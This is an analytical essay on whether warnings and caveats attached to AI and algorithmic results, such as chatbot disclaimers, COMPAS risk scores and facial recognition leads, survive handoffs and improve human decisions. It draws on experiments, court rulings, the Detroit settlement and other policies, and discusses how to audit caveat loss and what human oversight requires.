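Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people each read about ten of 24 short paragraphs of general information about money, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one at the end in ordinary or bold type, or in a banner at the top. Half the paragraphs contained persuasive wording, such as "experts recommend". The disclaimer on AI paragraphs warned that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete", while those on money and health paragraphs stated only that the text was not financial or medical advice.

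After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted it, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average influence ratings were 3.24 for the AI disclaimer, 3.27 for finance and 3.23 for medicine. The AI disclaimer was blunter than the other two but seemed to have no more influence. Trust in the AI paragraphs averaged 3.84, well above the middle of the scale.

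Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox, but the evidence is a few written comments rather than a measured rise in trust. A source that admits its limits may deserve more trust in general, but it would be a mistake to trust a particular claim more because of a warning that it might be wrong.

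A more basic problem with the influence ratings is that participants gave an average of 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer to influence them. The three kinds of disclaimer scored between 3.23 and 3.40, and the differences were not statistically significant. Perhaps the disclaimers did very little, or perhaps people cannot tell what influenced them and chose a number near the middle. Todkar reports trust by subject and by persuasive wording, but does not compare trust with and without a disclaimer, which would have been a better test. Participants also had no decision to make, so the study shows little about behaviour.

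### More caution, but not better judgement

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured decisions. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from the AI model GPT-4o that was often deliberately wrong, and then answered again, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

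One group saw the advice as the model wrote it. The second saw the same advice with a reminder at the end of every answer to verify it. For the third, the researchers highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth got an argument or a calculation that stopped before the answer, which they had to work out themselves.

A caveat is useful if it makes people reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. Bo and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

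appropriate reliance = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A disclaimer can make readers more suspicious of AI advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose readers follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice. If a disclaimer lowers these figures to 45% and 30%, the AI causes fewer mistakes but also helps less, and readers are still 1.5 times as likely to follow good advice as bad.

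This is roughly what happened in most of the tests. The changes tended to reduce reliance on bad advice but usually did not improve the ratio. The exception was the plain disclaimer on the logic questions, where people followed less of the bad advice and more of the good. The disclaimer had no such benefit in the jar task.

Even on the logic questions, none of the changes significantly improved the final answers. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. If participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have reached 62.1%. Their confidence was also a poor guide, since in some conditions it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen well.

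The result for the plain disclaimer is still a reason not to dismiss general warnings. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a general warning reduced students' reliance on incorrect AI guidance. But each participant in their own experiment saw only four pieces of advice, and the researchers caution that the effect may fade as people get used to the disclaimer.

### Showing how sure the AI is

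A display of the AI's confidence could influence readers more than a disclaimer, because it can differ from answer to answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people without medical expertise eight hard medical questions. Each came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could check the answers by searching the web or following links. The researchers varied only how they displayed the model's uncertainty.

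| Uncertainty shown for | Effect compared with showing none |
|---|---|
| The whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers, but no more agreement with the AI |
| Each step of the reasoning | The same, and less checking of outside sources |
| Individual words | More agreement with the AI |

No display reliably improved accuracy, and the more detailed ones had unwanted effects. People who saw a score for each step may have relied on the scores instead of looking things up. Readers who saw shading on individual words may have assumed that the unshaded words were safe. The experiment did not test either explanation.

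The scores were also part of the problem. To keep the test realistic, Villavicencio and colleagues used common methods of estimating uncertainty and did not select answers with good estimates. AI models are often confident when they are wrong. If the confidence display does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, following it perfectly will not make a reader more accurate.

Verbal expressions of uncertainty can change how much readers rely on an answer, but the effect depends on the wording. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but...", which makes clear who is in doubt, reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Readers also disagree about what probability words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that, among common expressions, "possible" has the widest spread, with some people putting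 it near zero and others near 50%. A family doctor could reasonably read "possible nodule" either way.

Numbers avoid that ambiguity, but the score for the whole answer did not change how often people agreed with the AI. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes a comparison of words with graphics in which intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words but inconsistent with both. None of these experiments directly compared how words and numbers affect the quality of people's decisions, so it is too early to prefer either on that basis.

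Some uncertainty displays have improved how people work. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 study by Schaekermann and others in which an AI assistant flagged cases where experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for the competing answers. Experts reviewed a significantly larger share of the contentious cases with this assistant than with an ordinary one. Whether they then corrected the AI's labels accurately depended on how relevant the arguments were. Dreslin and Baweja conclude that people benefit most from learning why a system is uncertain, which fits Shi and colleagues' complaint that a single score does not show what to check.

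### Five cautions for a judge

Courts can require caveats too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, software that scores a person's risk of committing another crime. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which indicated a high risk on all three of the software's scales.

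The risk report on Loomis already warned that its scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The trial judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, including six in confinement.

The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores, provided that the scores were not the deciding factor. It required judges to explain what else supported the sentence. It also required future reports containing a score to list the limits on its use, along with five cautions:

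- The developer treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how COMPAS weighs different factors.
- The scores are based on group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
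- Its developers designed it to help prison and probation staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. They are more informative than "COMPAS can make mistakes", but they don't help a judge work out how much to adjust for the problems they describe. A judge who reads the third caution learns that a minority defendant's score may be too high, but not whether it is too high in this case or by how much. The list is also the same for every defendant, like the warning on a face search result.

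The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and found that he had given the score little or no weight. If so, the original warning had nothing to correct, but if the score did influence him, the warning failed. His account cannot settle whether it did, because judges may be no better than Todkar's participants at knowing what influenced them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the ruling eased the court's concerns about risk scores without reducing the harm the scores could do.

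Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the required cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The cautions changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence in their answers, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying which defendants had reoffended.

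The results were much the same when the researchers rewrote the cautions in plain language and when they added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. Only a much stronger version, which combined prominent graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, clearly affected decisions. It made people less likely to follow the machine, but they rejected its advice more when it was closer to the truth, so the warning did more harm than good.

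This is the most direct evidence on the Wisconsin cautions, and it shows that measuring only beliefs can be misleading. If the study had measured only risk estimates, the cautions would have seemed to work. But the participants were not judges, and they decided on bail instead of sentences. No study seems to have compared real Wisconsin sentences before and after the ruling.

### Do judges rely on the score in the first place?

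Warnings like Wisconsin's are meant to counter automation bias. In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research on risk scores in criminal courts and find little sign of automation bias among judges. In the first randomised trial in a real court, covering 1,891 cases, judges who received a risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges working without the tool. Other studies found that judges often overrode such recommendations, and in one, the tool's influence fell over time.

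The 70% figure alone doesn't show that judges deferred to the tool, since they would often have made the same decision anyway. The lack of difference in accuracy is more informative, though it could also arise if some judges relied on the tool too much and others too little. In the radiology experiment described earlier, by contrast, wrong AI results made doctors miss more cancers. Automation bias therefore seems to depend on the task and the person, so a caveat that helps a radiologist who trusts the software too much could make a sceptical judge ignore a useful score.

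### What makes a caveat work?

A caveat is more likely to help if it identifies a specific problem. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025) gave 18 people a history quiz with AI answers, some of which contained mistakes. One group saw no warning, another saw a standard reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and a third saw warnings about the particular problem in an answer.

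| | No warning | Standard warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer correct | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Subtle mistake or biased wording | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Clear factual mistake | 56% | 69% | 81% |

The table shows how often participants answered correctly. The pattern is encouraging, but the study was a pilot. The figures match groups of six people answering six questions of each kind, so the 12-point advantage of specific warnings for clear mistakes amounts to four answers out of 36. The specific warnings also depended on software that could find the mistake. One participant wondered why a system that could detect a mistake could not give the right answer. A specific warning makes sense when the system can locate a problem but not fix it, but if the system can do both, the developer should have it correct the answer.

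Warnings should also help more when they are rare, because readers have limited time to check. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a reader can check 200. If every answer has the same warning, the reader has to choose at random and will find about 20 of the wrong answers. If the system puts a warning on only 200 answers, including 70 of the wrong ones, the reader can check those and find all 70. The other 30 wrong answers have no warning, so the reader may trust them more.

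People also get used to frequent warnings and stop responding to them, an effect called habituation. *Project Hermes* (2026) cites older clinical research in which healthcare staff overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts and similar warnings. Overriding a false alarm is the right decision, so these figures aren't error rates. But staff who are used to false alarms may also override a real one. Varying a warning's appearance can slow habituation, according to research cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots.

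Short experiments cannot measure this decline. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) splits the effect of a tool into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

For example, suppose a warning initially makes 30% of readers check an answer, but only 10% after a year of seeing it every day. The immediate effect is 30 percentage points, the habituation effect is −20, and the total is 10. An experiment with four or eight questions measures little more than the immediate effect. Researchers can use the same method to study automation bias, since people may also accept a tool's advice more often as they get used to it. None of the experiments above compared a warning on every answer with a warning on only the doubtful ones, so the case for showing fewer warnings rests on this reasoning and on research into other kinds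 of alert.

There is even less evidence on timing. Moving the disclaimer from the end of a paragraph to the top made no clear difference in Todkar's study. Engel and Grgić-Hlača had most participants decide on bail before seeing the machine's prediction, which might have fixed their opinions too early for the cautions to matter. But the cautions had no effect on bail decisions even when participants saw the prediction first. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best on new users and in brief interactions, but they did not test this.

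The best evidence from real decisions is about telling readers what to do. Kentucky's judges already received a rating of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant when a June 2011 law added a recommendation to set no money bail for those at low or moderate risk. In the months before the law, judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. The risk calculation did not change, so the economist Alex Albright could study the effect of the recommendation alone.

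Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. A score of 13 now came with a recommendation of no money bail, while a score of 14 came with no recommendation. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that decisions to release without money bail rose by 50% just below the line and did not change just above it. The effect is much larger than risk tools have usually had on judges, though it applies only to defendants near the line.

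Albright thinks the recommendation worked because judges could now blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. A software company's printed advice would not offer the same protection. The detective in Williams's case had only a general call for further investigation. If an official rule had required evidence unrelated to the suspect's face before he could request a warrant, he would have known what to do, and his supervisor would have had a reason to send the request back.

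## What keeps a caveat attached to a result?

Detroit adopted a rule of this kind in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. It also agreed to pay him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The full agreement is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The city did not admit liability, but the court can enforce the terms for four years.

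Detroit police had already tried relying on a warning. Their September 2019 policy described a face recognition result as only a lead and called for further investigation (Wessler, 2024, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*). They still arrested Williams four months later and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. In Woodruff's case, they followed the search with a photo lineup, but they built the lineup around the search result. The police chief later acknowledged that going straight from a search to a lineup could taint the lineup.

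### What Detroit agreed to

Most of the new rules correspond to something that went wrong in Williams's case.

| What happened to Williams | What Detroit now requires |
|---|---|
| The warrant request reported "a hit" and left out the warning | Officers must attach the full lead report to the request |
| The search returned his expired licence photograph but not his newer one | The report must give the photograph's date, and the number and dates of his other photographs in the database |
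| A consultant who had not seen the thief in person picked him out | Only people who saw the offender in person may view a lineup |
| Detectives who knew which man was the suspect stood nearby | An officer who doesn't know must show the photographs, one at a time |
| A sergeant with a mainly administrative job approved the request | Two commanding officers must approve it in writing |

The most important change is that officers may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a search result and a lineup identification. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone data. A supervisor must confirm that independent evidence exists before anyone holds a photo lineup, so a witness can no longer be the first to "confirm" a lookalike.

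The lead report must identify anything about the image that could make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. If police charge anyone in a case where they used facial recognition, they must give the report to the prosecutor. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) notes that defence lawyers may then be able to get it. The form has a box for how many faces the search produced, but not for what they looked like, which is the information Willie Lynch wanted in Florida.

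Detroit also has to train the detectives who receive search results, not just the examiners who run the searches. This would include an officer in the position of Dillon's investigator. The training covers how a search works, why image quality matters, and the lower accuracy that studies have found for people with darker skin.

Some safeguards are weaker than they look. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, but they may all be judging the same resemblance. The ACLU's complaint for Dillon cites average error rates of about 30% among professional face examiners in simulated tasks. If two examiners made such errors independently, both would be wrong 9% of the time, but a good lookalike is likely to fool both. The form also lets a detective tick "witness statements" as further evidence. That could mean a witness saw the suspect's car or picked him from a lineup, so the commanding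 officers have to ask which.

### Has Detroit followed the rules?

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) counts nine searches in 2025 up to 28 December. One produced a lead, and none broke the policy. The department compiled these figures itself, and nine searches are too few to prove much, because even if one search in ten broke the rules, there would be a 39% chance of finding no violations among nine. The finding of no violations also covers only the searches, so it doesn't show whether detectives attached the lead report to a warrant request.

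Detroit police have cut their use of facial recognition. The department ran 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and 28 in 2024. The department told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that the new policies caused the drop, but they can explain only part of it. BridgeDetroit dates the changes to August 2024, and even if all 28 searches that year had come before then, the average would have been four a month, about half the 2023 rate. Woodruff's lawsuit and the publicity around it may have made officers more careful before the settlement did.

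The share of searches that produced a lead also fell, from 60% of 115 requests in 2020 to one of nine in 2025. The drop is unlikely to be chance. If each search still had a 60% chance of producing a lead, nine searches would produce at most one lead less than 1% of the time. Examiners may have become stricter, or the images and databases may have changed.

The settlement also required an audit of past cases, which should be more informative. Within 180 days, the department had to examine arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record whether police had held a lineup in each case and what independent evidence they had. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to tell the prosecutor. In 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary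 of the findings. The department also said it had no figures on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction.

Detroit's record is good evidence that police can manage with far fewer searches. But it includes only one lead in a year, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the caveats now reach a judge.

### Indiana's narrower rule

Indiana has had a similar statewide rule since July 2025. Under Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who used facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. The rule does not block arrests, so an officer could still request a warrant without holding a lineup, though the request would need probable cause.

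The wording also became looser as the bill moved through the legislature. The original draft required a basis "independent of" facial recognition. The committee version of the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025) changed this to "other evidence, in addition to" facial recognition. If a detective compares the search result with the security video and thinks the faces match, that judgment is arguably other evidence, but it relies on the same resemblance as the search.

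The committee version would have let a defendant cite a breach of the lineup rules in court to support a claim of mistaken identification. That would have given police a reason to comply even if no supervisor was checking. The Indiana Lawyer's *State legislation would change police lineups* reports that legislators also removed a requirement that officers tell witnesses the suspect might not be in the lineup.

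### Four remedies compared

Detroit's agreement combines several remedies that an organisation could also adopt separately.

| Remedy | How it works | Main support | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required field | The sender has to fill in the caveat before passing on the result | Reminders preserved more reliability information in the voice-message experiments | The sender enters a stock phrase |
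| A link to the original output | Later readers can recover what others left out | Comparing documents exposes omissions | Readers don't open it, or can't |
| A ban on bare scores | A number cannot travel without an explanation | "93% match" misled readers in Dillon's case | The sender writes "strong match" instead |
| A rule that blocks action | Nobody can act until independent evidence exists | Kentucky's bail recommendation changed what judges did | Someone counts a repeat of the same evidence as independent |

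A required field is most useful when the answer differs from case to case. Detroit's form has the same long warning at the top of all three pages, which officers will soon learn to skip. The space for faults in each image is more promising, because the examiner has to look at the image to describe them. But the examiner could write "image adequate" instead, and a supervisor who checks only for blanks would accept it.

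A link to a caveat helps only if it survives each handoff and the reader opens it. If a written caveat has a 50% chance of surviving each of four handoffs, it reaches the last reader about 6% of the time. A link with a 90% chance of surviving each handoff arrives about 66% of the time, but if only one reader in five opens it, only about 13% see the caveat. Requiring a judge's clerk to open every link would help far more than making the link more durable.

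The original also has to exist when someone needs it. Detroit must keep its log of searches for at least one year. Williams sued about two years after the search that named him, so a department that deleted its log after the one-year minimum would no longer have had the record.

A ban on bare scores deals with the part of a result that people find easiest to quote. Numbers changed less than words in the retelling chains, which is a problem if readers misunderstand the number. Detroit's lead report has no box for a score, which prevents another "93% match" but also removes some evidence. Leaving out the score doesn't stop overstatement either, since the detective in Williams's case wrote "a hit" without one.

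A rule that blocks arrests until police find independent evidence doesn't require the officer to understand the caveat, but it can leave some guilty people free. As an invented example, suppose police have 100 leads, of which 60 are right, and find independent evidence against 45 of the guilty suspects and two of the innocent ones. Without the rule, arresting everyone would mean 40 wrongful arrests. With it, police make 47 arrests, two of them wrongful, and 15 guilty people stay free unless more evidence turns up. The benefit depends on the evidence being independent of the original lead.

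### Should the next reader see the score at all?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, goes further than banning bare scores by hiding the score from most of the people who handle a case later. Since August 2016, its child welfare office has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports possible neglect. The tool uses county records, such as past welfare cases and jail bookings, to score the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years, from 1 to 20. A call screener and a supervisor use the score to help decide whether to investigate.

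According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), only those two people can see the score, not the investigators or the courts. Fortune (2023) reported that families and their lawyers could not see it either.

Before Allegheny County began using risk scores to screen calls to its child maltreatment hotline, two ethicists reviewed the plan. In their review, included in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), they warned that a high score could stigmatise a family and encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. They recommended giving scores only to trained staff who needed them. Detroit forbids officers to tell a lineup witness that facial recognition produced a lead, based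 on the same reasoning.

Hiding the score keeps the investigator's opinion more independent. From December 2016 to November 2018, the office accepted for services 45% of investigated referrals in the highest score category, compared with 35% in the low category. Investigators hadn't seen the scores, so they could not have been deferring to them, unlike the radiologists who saw fake AI results. The score and the investigator's opinion are still not fully independent, since an investigator may learn about the same family history that raised the score.

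The main objection is that families cannot challenge information they cannot see. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told Ho and Burke (2022) in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* that families should have "all of the information in their file". In a survey early in the tool's use, nearly three-quarters of call screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. If a missing or mistaken record helped start an investigation, the parents may be the only people able to spot the error.

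By 2019 the county thought the office was still turning away too many high-risk cases after investigating them, or handling them badly. It considered giving the score to the manager who decides how quickly to respond, or to supervisors who check investigators' work. It also worried about giving too much weight to one source of evidence.

Delaying the score could meet both concerns. An investigator could record a first assessment without it, then see the score and its known limits before closing the case. The family's lawyer could receive the score at the same point. Larimer County, Colorado, was testing a similar tool and planned to share scores with families if it went ahead, according to WHYY's copy of Ho and Burke's story.

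Allegheny also provides some evidence on required fields. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who decides not to must give a written reason. Supervisors investigated only 61% of these referrals, compared with 47% in the next category down. The county concluded that the default had made staff agree with the tool only slightly more often. Staff may often have been right to disagree, since many of the children were older and the allegations did not seem like abuse or neglect. But having to write down a reason evidently didn't stop supervisors from doing what they already thought best.

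### Labels on police reports written with AI

California now requires a label on police reports that officers write with AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Every page must name the AI program and state that the report "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence", as the law firm LCW explains in *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025).

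Repeating the label on every page is sensible, because a prosecutor who receives only page three will still see it. But "fully or in part" covers both a report that software wrote entirely and one in which it supplied a single sentence, so the reader can't tell which sentences to check.

California police who use AI to write a report must keep the first draft, which an analysis for the California Legislature defines as the initial text produced solely by AI. They must keep it for as long as the final report, according to a California State Senate press release. A defence lawyer can then compare the two to see what the officer changed. EFF, a digital rights group, had complained that the technology was built to hide which parts AI had written, and that this made it hard to tell whether an officer was lying about it.

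The draft shows what the officer edited, but a reader needs the recording to check whether the software described the scene correctly. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and links the report to the audio or video it was based on. It also describes a signed statement from the officer that the facts are true. An officer could meet that requirement without watching the video again, which would defeat its purpose.

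The label can also be lost when a detective copies a paragraph from the report into an affidavit without the notice at the bottom of the page. Even readers who see the label can't learn from it how police found the suspect, because it concerns only how they wrote the report. New Jersey addresses that separately by requiring defendants to be notified when police have used facial recognition, according to BridgeDetroit.

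Images and videos can carry a more technical kind of label called Content Credentials, which are records attached to a file that can show who made it, how they edited it and whether they used AI. A digital signature makes it hard to alter the record without leaving a trace, but it doesn't stop anyone from removing the record. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and a website may delete it when compressing an upload. A viewer then sees an ordinary picture, with nothing to show whether it ever had a record. To test a platform, a researcher would have to upload a labelled picture, download it and check for the record. They would also have to check whether the platform displays the record, because it is little use to viewers if they never see it.

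### Rewriting the "93% match" email

The email in Dillon's case is not public, so this example is invented. A sergeant writes, "Ran your photo through facial recognition. 93% match to Mr A. Licence photo attached." The form below contains the same result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Mr A is one of 20 possible lookalikes from a poor image |
| Candidates | The software lists 20 faces in every search, even if the offender is not in the database |
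| Score | 93 on this product's scale of 0 to 100; the next three faces scored 92, 92 and 91. A score is not the chance that he is the offender |
| Image quality | Poor: a phone photograph of a screen, with the face turned away and in shadow |
| Other photographs of Mr A | Two in the database; the search returned neither |
| Permitted use | Inquiries only. Do not request a warrant or hold a lineup on the basis of this result |
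| Checks still needed | His location that night; the restaurant's order records; scars or other marks. Record every result, including any that point away from him |
| Original | Link to the full candidate list, and the examiner's phone number |

The candidate count and the other scores on the form do the most to keep the caveat attached to the result. An investigator who sees four faces with scores from 91 to 93 has an obvious reason to wonder about the other three. Nobody needs to understand how the software calculates a score to use the form.

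The list of checks fills a gap in the Jacksonville Beach policy. According to Dillon's complaint, that policy did not specify what evidence officers needed before a lineup or a warrant, or what they had to tell a judge about the technology's limits. Training materials for the FACES database also left the decision to the user and gave no procedure for making it. The form lists evidence that could clear Mr A, and the instruction to record every result is meant to stop investigators from omitting inconvenient ones.

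A busy investigator will probably copy only the form's top line, so that line has to include the caveat. It therefore reads "one of 20 possible lookalikes from a poor image" instead of "match: Mr A" with the doubts further down. Cautious wording of this kind lasted best in the press-release trial. The labelled fields may also help if an AI system later summarises the file, as they did in Kwon's tests.

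### How to audit a chain

An organisation can find where it loses caveats by following the same cases from one document to the next. Suppose an auditor takes 180 cases in which a laboratory report warned that the image was poor. Each report led to an email to a detective and then to an affidavit, the sworn statement a judge reads before signing a warrant. The auditor checks whether the warning appears in each email and affidavit.

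| Document | Cases with the warning | Kept since the previous document | Kept since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory report | 180 | | 100% |
| Email | 120 | 67% | 67% |
| Affidavit | 40 | 33% | 22% |

The retention rate is 120/180 for the first handoff and 40/120 for the second. Multiplying the two gives 22%, the same as 40/180.

The handoff from email to affidavit should be fixed first because that would preserve the most warnings. If every email included the warning but detectives copied it at the current rate, 60 affidavits would include it. If detectives copied every warning they received, 120 would, without any change to the emails. Under Detroit's rule, detectives would have to attach the laboratory report itself to the affidavit, so the warning could reach the judge in all 180 cases, even when the email left it out.

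The auditor has to leave out cases that never reached the next handoff. Suppose detectives had dropped the suspect in 60 of the 120 cases where the email had the warning, so they never wrote an affidavit. The rate for the second handoff would then be 40 out of 60, or 67%, which is no worse than the first. The warning may even have worked in some of the dropped cases by persuading a detective to look elsewhere, so counting them as losses would treat a successful caveat as a failure.

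Comparing totals can also hide caveats that somebody restored. If ten of the 40 warnings in the affidavits were missing from the email and were restored only because the detective phoned the laboratory, then only 30 survived the second handoff, and the retention rate would be 25%. The ten phone calls would be worth studying, since they show that detectives can recover a lost caveat.

Someone also has to decide what counts as the warning. A specific warning, such as "the image was poor," should not get the same mark as a general one, such as "as with any image, quality may vary." Two people should judge the documents separately and record whether each warning is intact, altered or missing, because coders in the voice-message experiments often disagreed about much simpler messages.

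Small departments may not have enough cases. With 18 reports, 12 emails and four affidavits, the rates would be the same, but the margins of error would run from roughly 44% to 84% for the first handoff and from 14% to 61% for the second. With margins that wide, the auditor could not be confident that the second was worse. Several departments that use the same laboratory could combine their cases.

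The count of warnings should go alongside a check of whether independent evidence supported each arrest, as Detroit's auditors had to determine. An auditor who counted only warnings would pass an affidavit that repeats the warning word for word but offers nothing else against the suspect, as the Detroit detective's file did before he requested the warrant for Williams. The same auditor would fail an affidavit that omits the warning but reports that police found the stolen watches in the suspect's house.

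## Can people oversee an AI system if its caveats never reach them?

An audit can show an organisation where it loses caveats, but many laws and policies rely on a simpler safeguard. They let an agency use an AI system as long as a person makes the final decision. The case against relying on that person alone has four steps:

1. A person can oversee an AI system only if they can judge when to distrust it.
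2. To judge that, they need to know how reliable each result is.
3. When a result passes through several people, the one with the authority to act on it often lacks that information.
4. So naming a human decision-maker does not by itself provide oversight.

### Why a careful reviewer may approve everything

An invented example supports the second step. An AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer can reverse any of them but knows only that the system is right 90% of the time. Reversing a decision would usually turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the reviewer's best policy is to approve all 1,000.

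Now suppose 150 of the decisions come with a note about poor input data, and 90 of those 150 are wrong. A reviewer who reverses all 150 corrects 90 mistakes and adds 60 new ones, so 930 decisions are right instead of 900. The reviewer would do better still by looking into each of the 150 cases.

Rubber-stamping is the sensible choice for a conscientious reviewer who never received the caveats, and telling that reviewer to be more vigilant would not help. People tend to blame rubber-stamping on laziness or automation bias, but here the cause is the missing caveats.

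The first step is too strong. A person with other evidence can catch a wrong result without judging the software. A doctor can order a CT scan, and a detective can find out that the suspect lives 300 miles away. Detroit's rule works this way, because it requires officers to have independent evidence rather than to judge the search. An overseer therefore needs either information about the system's reliability or independent evidence. A caveat still matters in the second case, because it may prompt someone to look for that evidence.

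The word "often" in the third step is the least certain part of the argument. Police departments in many states have left their use of facial recognition out of their reports, but nobody has measured how often a judge or a manager lacks the caveats they need. Sometimes one person has both the information and the authority, like a radiologist who can see the scan and overrule the software.

The conclusion holds, but it doesn't imply that delivering the caveats would be enough. The detective in Robert Williams's case had a warning in bold capitals, and the cautions that Wisconsin requires did not change bail decisions when researchers tested them.

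In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them, even with the algorithm's output in front of them. He examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the algorithm, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green also worries that the policies make matters worse by easing scrutiny of the algorithm. For example, a city that would have hesitated to buy a flawed tool may go ahead because an official will sign off on each result.

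The randomised trial of a risk tool in a real court partly supports this view. Judges who had the tool felt free to depart from it but were no more accurate than judges without it. People who are allowed to overrule a system do not necessarily know when they should.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and then to submit that justification to public review. If results pass from person to person, the evidence would have to cover the last person who reads them. A trial with operators could show that they catch mistakes, but not whether a judge who later receives the results would catch them too.

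### Who takes the blame?

An overseer who had little chance of catching a mistake may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A newspaper column, *Moral crumple zones*, quotes her as saying that the arrangement protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". For example, software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible for the whole flight, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016).

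The column also mentions the operators in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signalled a valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. Nothing on the panel made clear that the light showed only whether the signal had been sent, so the operators had the authority to act but lacked a caveat they needed.

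In a cockpit or a control room, the nearest human at least sits in front of the system. After a result has changed hands several times, the person closest to the harm may have the least contact with the software. Most of the blame for the wrongful arrests has gone to police investigators, including the detective in the lawsuit that a Kentucky judge allowed to continue.

Some of this blame is fair, because the Detroit detective could have kept investigating. Elish is concerned with people who had limited control over what went wrong, so her idea better fits a prosecutor who approves a request without knowing how poor the image was. But punishing one officer does not change the email or form he worked from, and the next officer may also receive a result without its caveats.

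### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is more specific than most of the policies Green criticised. It places duties on the provider, which develops an AI system, and on the deployer, which uses it. Three articles matter most for high-risk systems, which include many that police would use to search for faces.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers clear instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known conditions that make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups |
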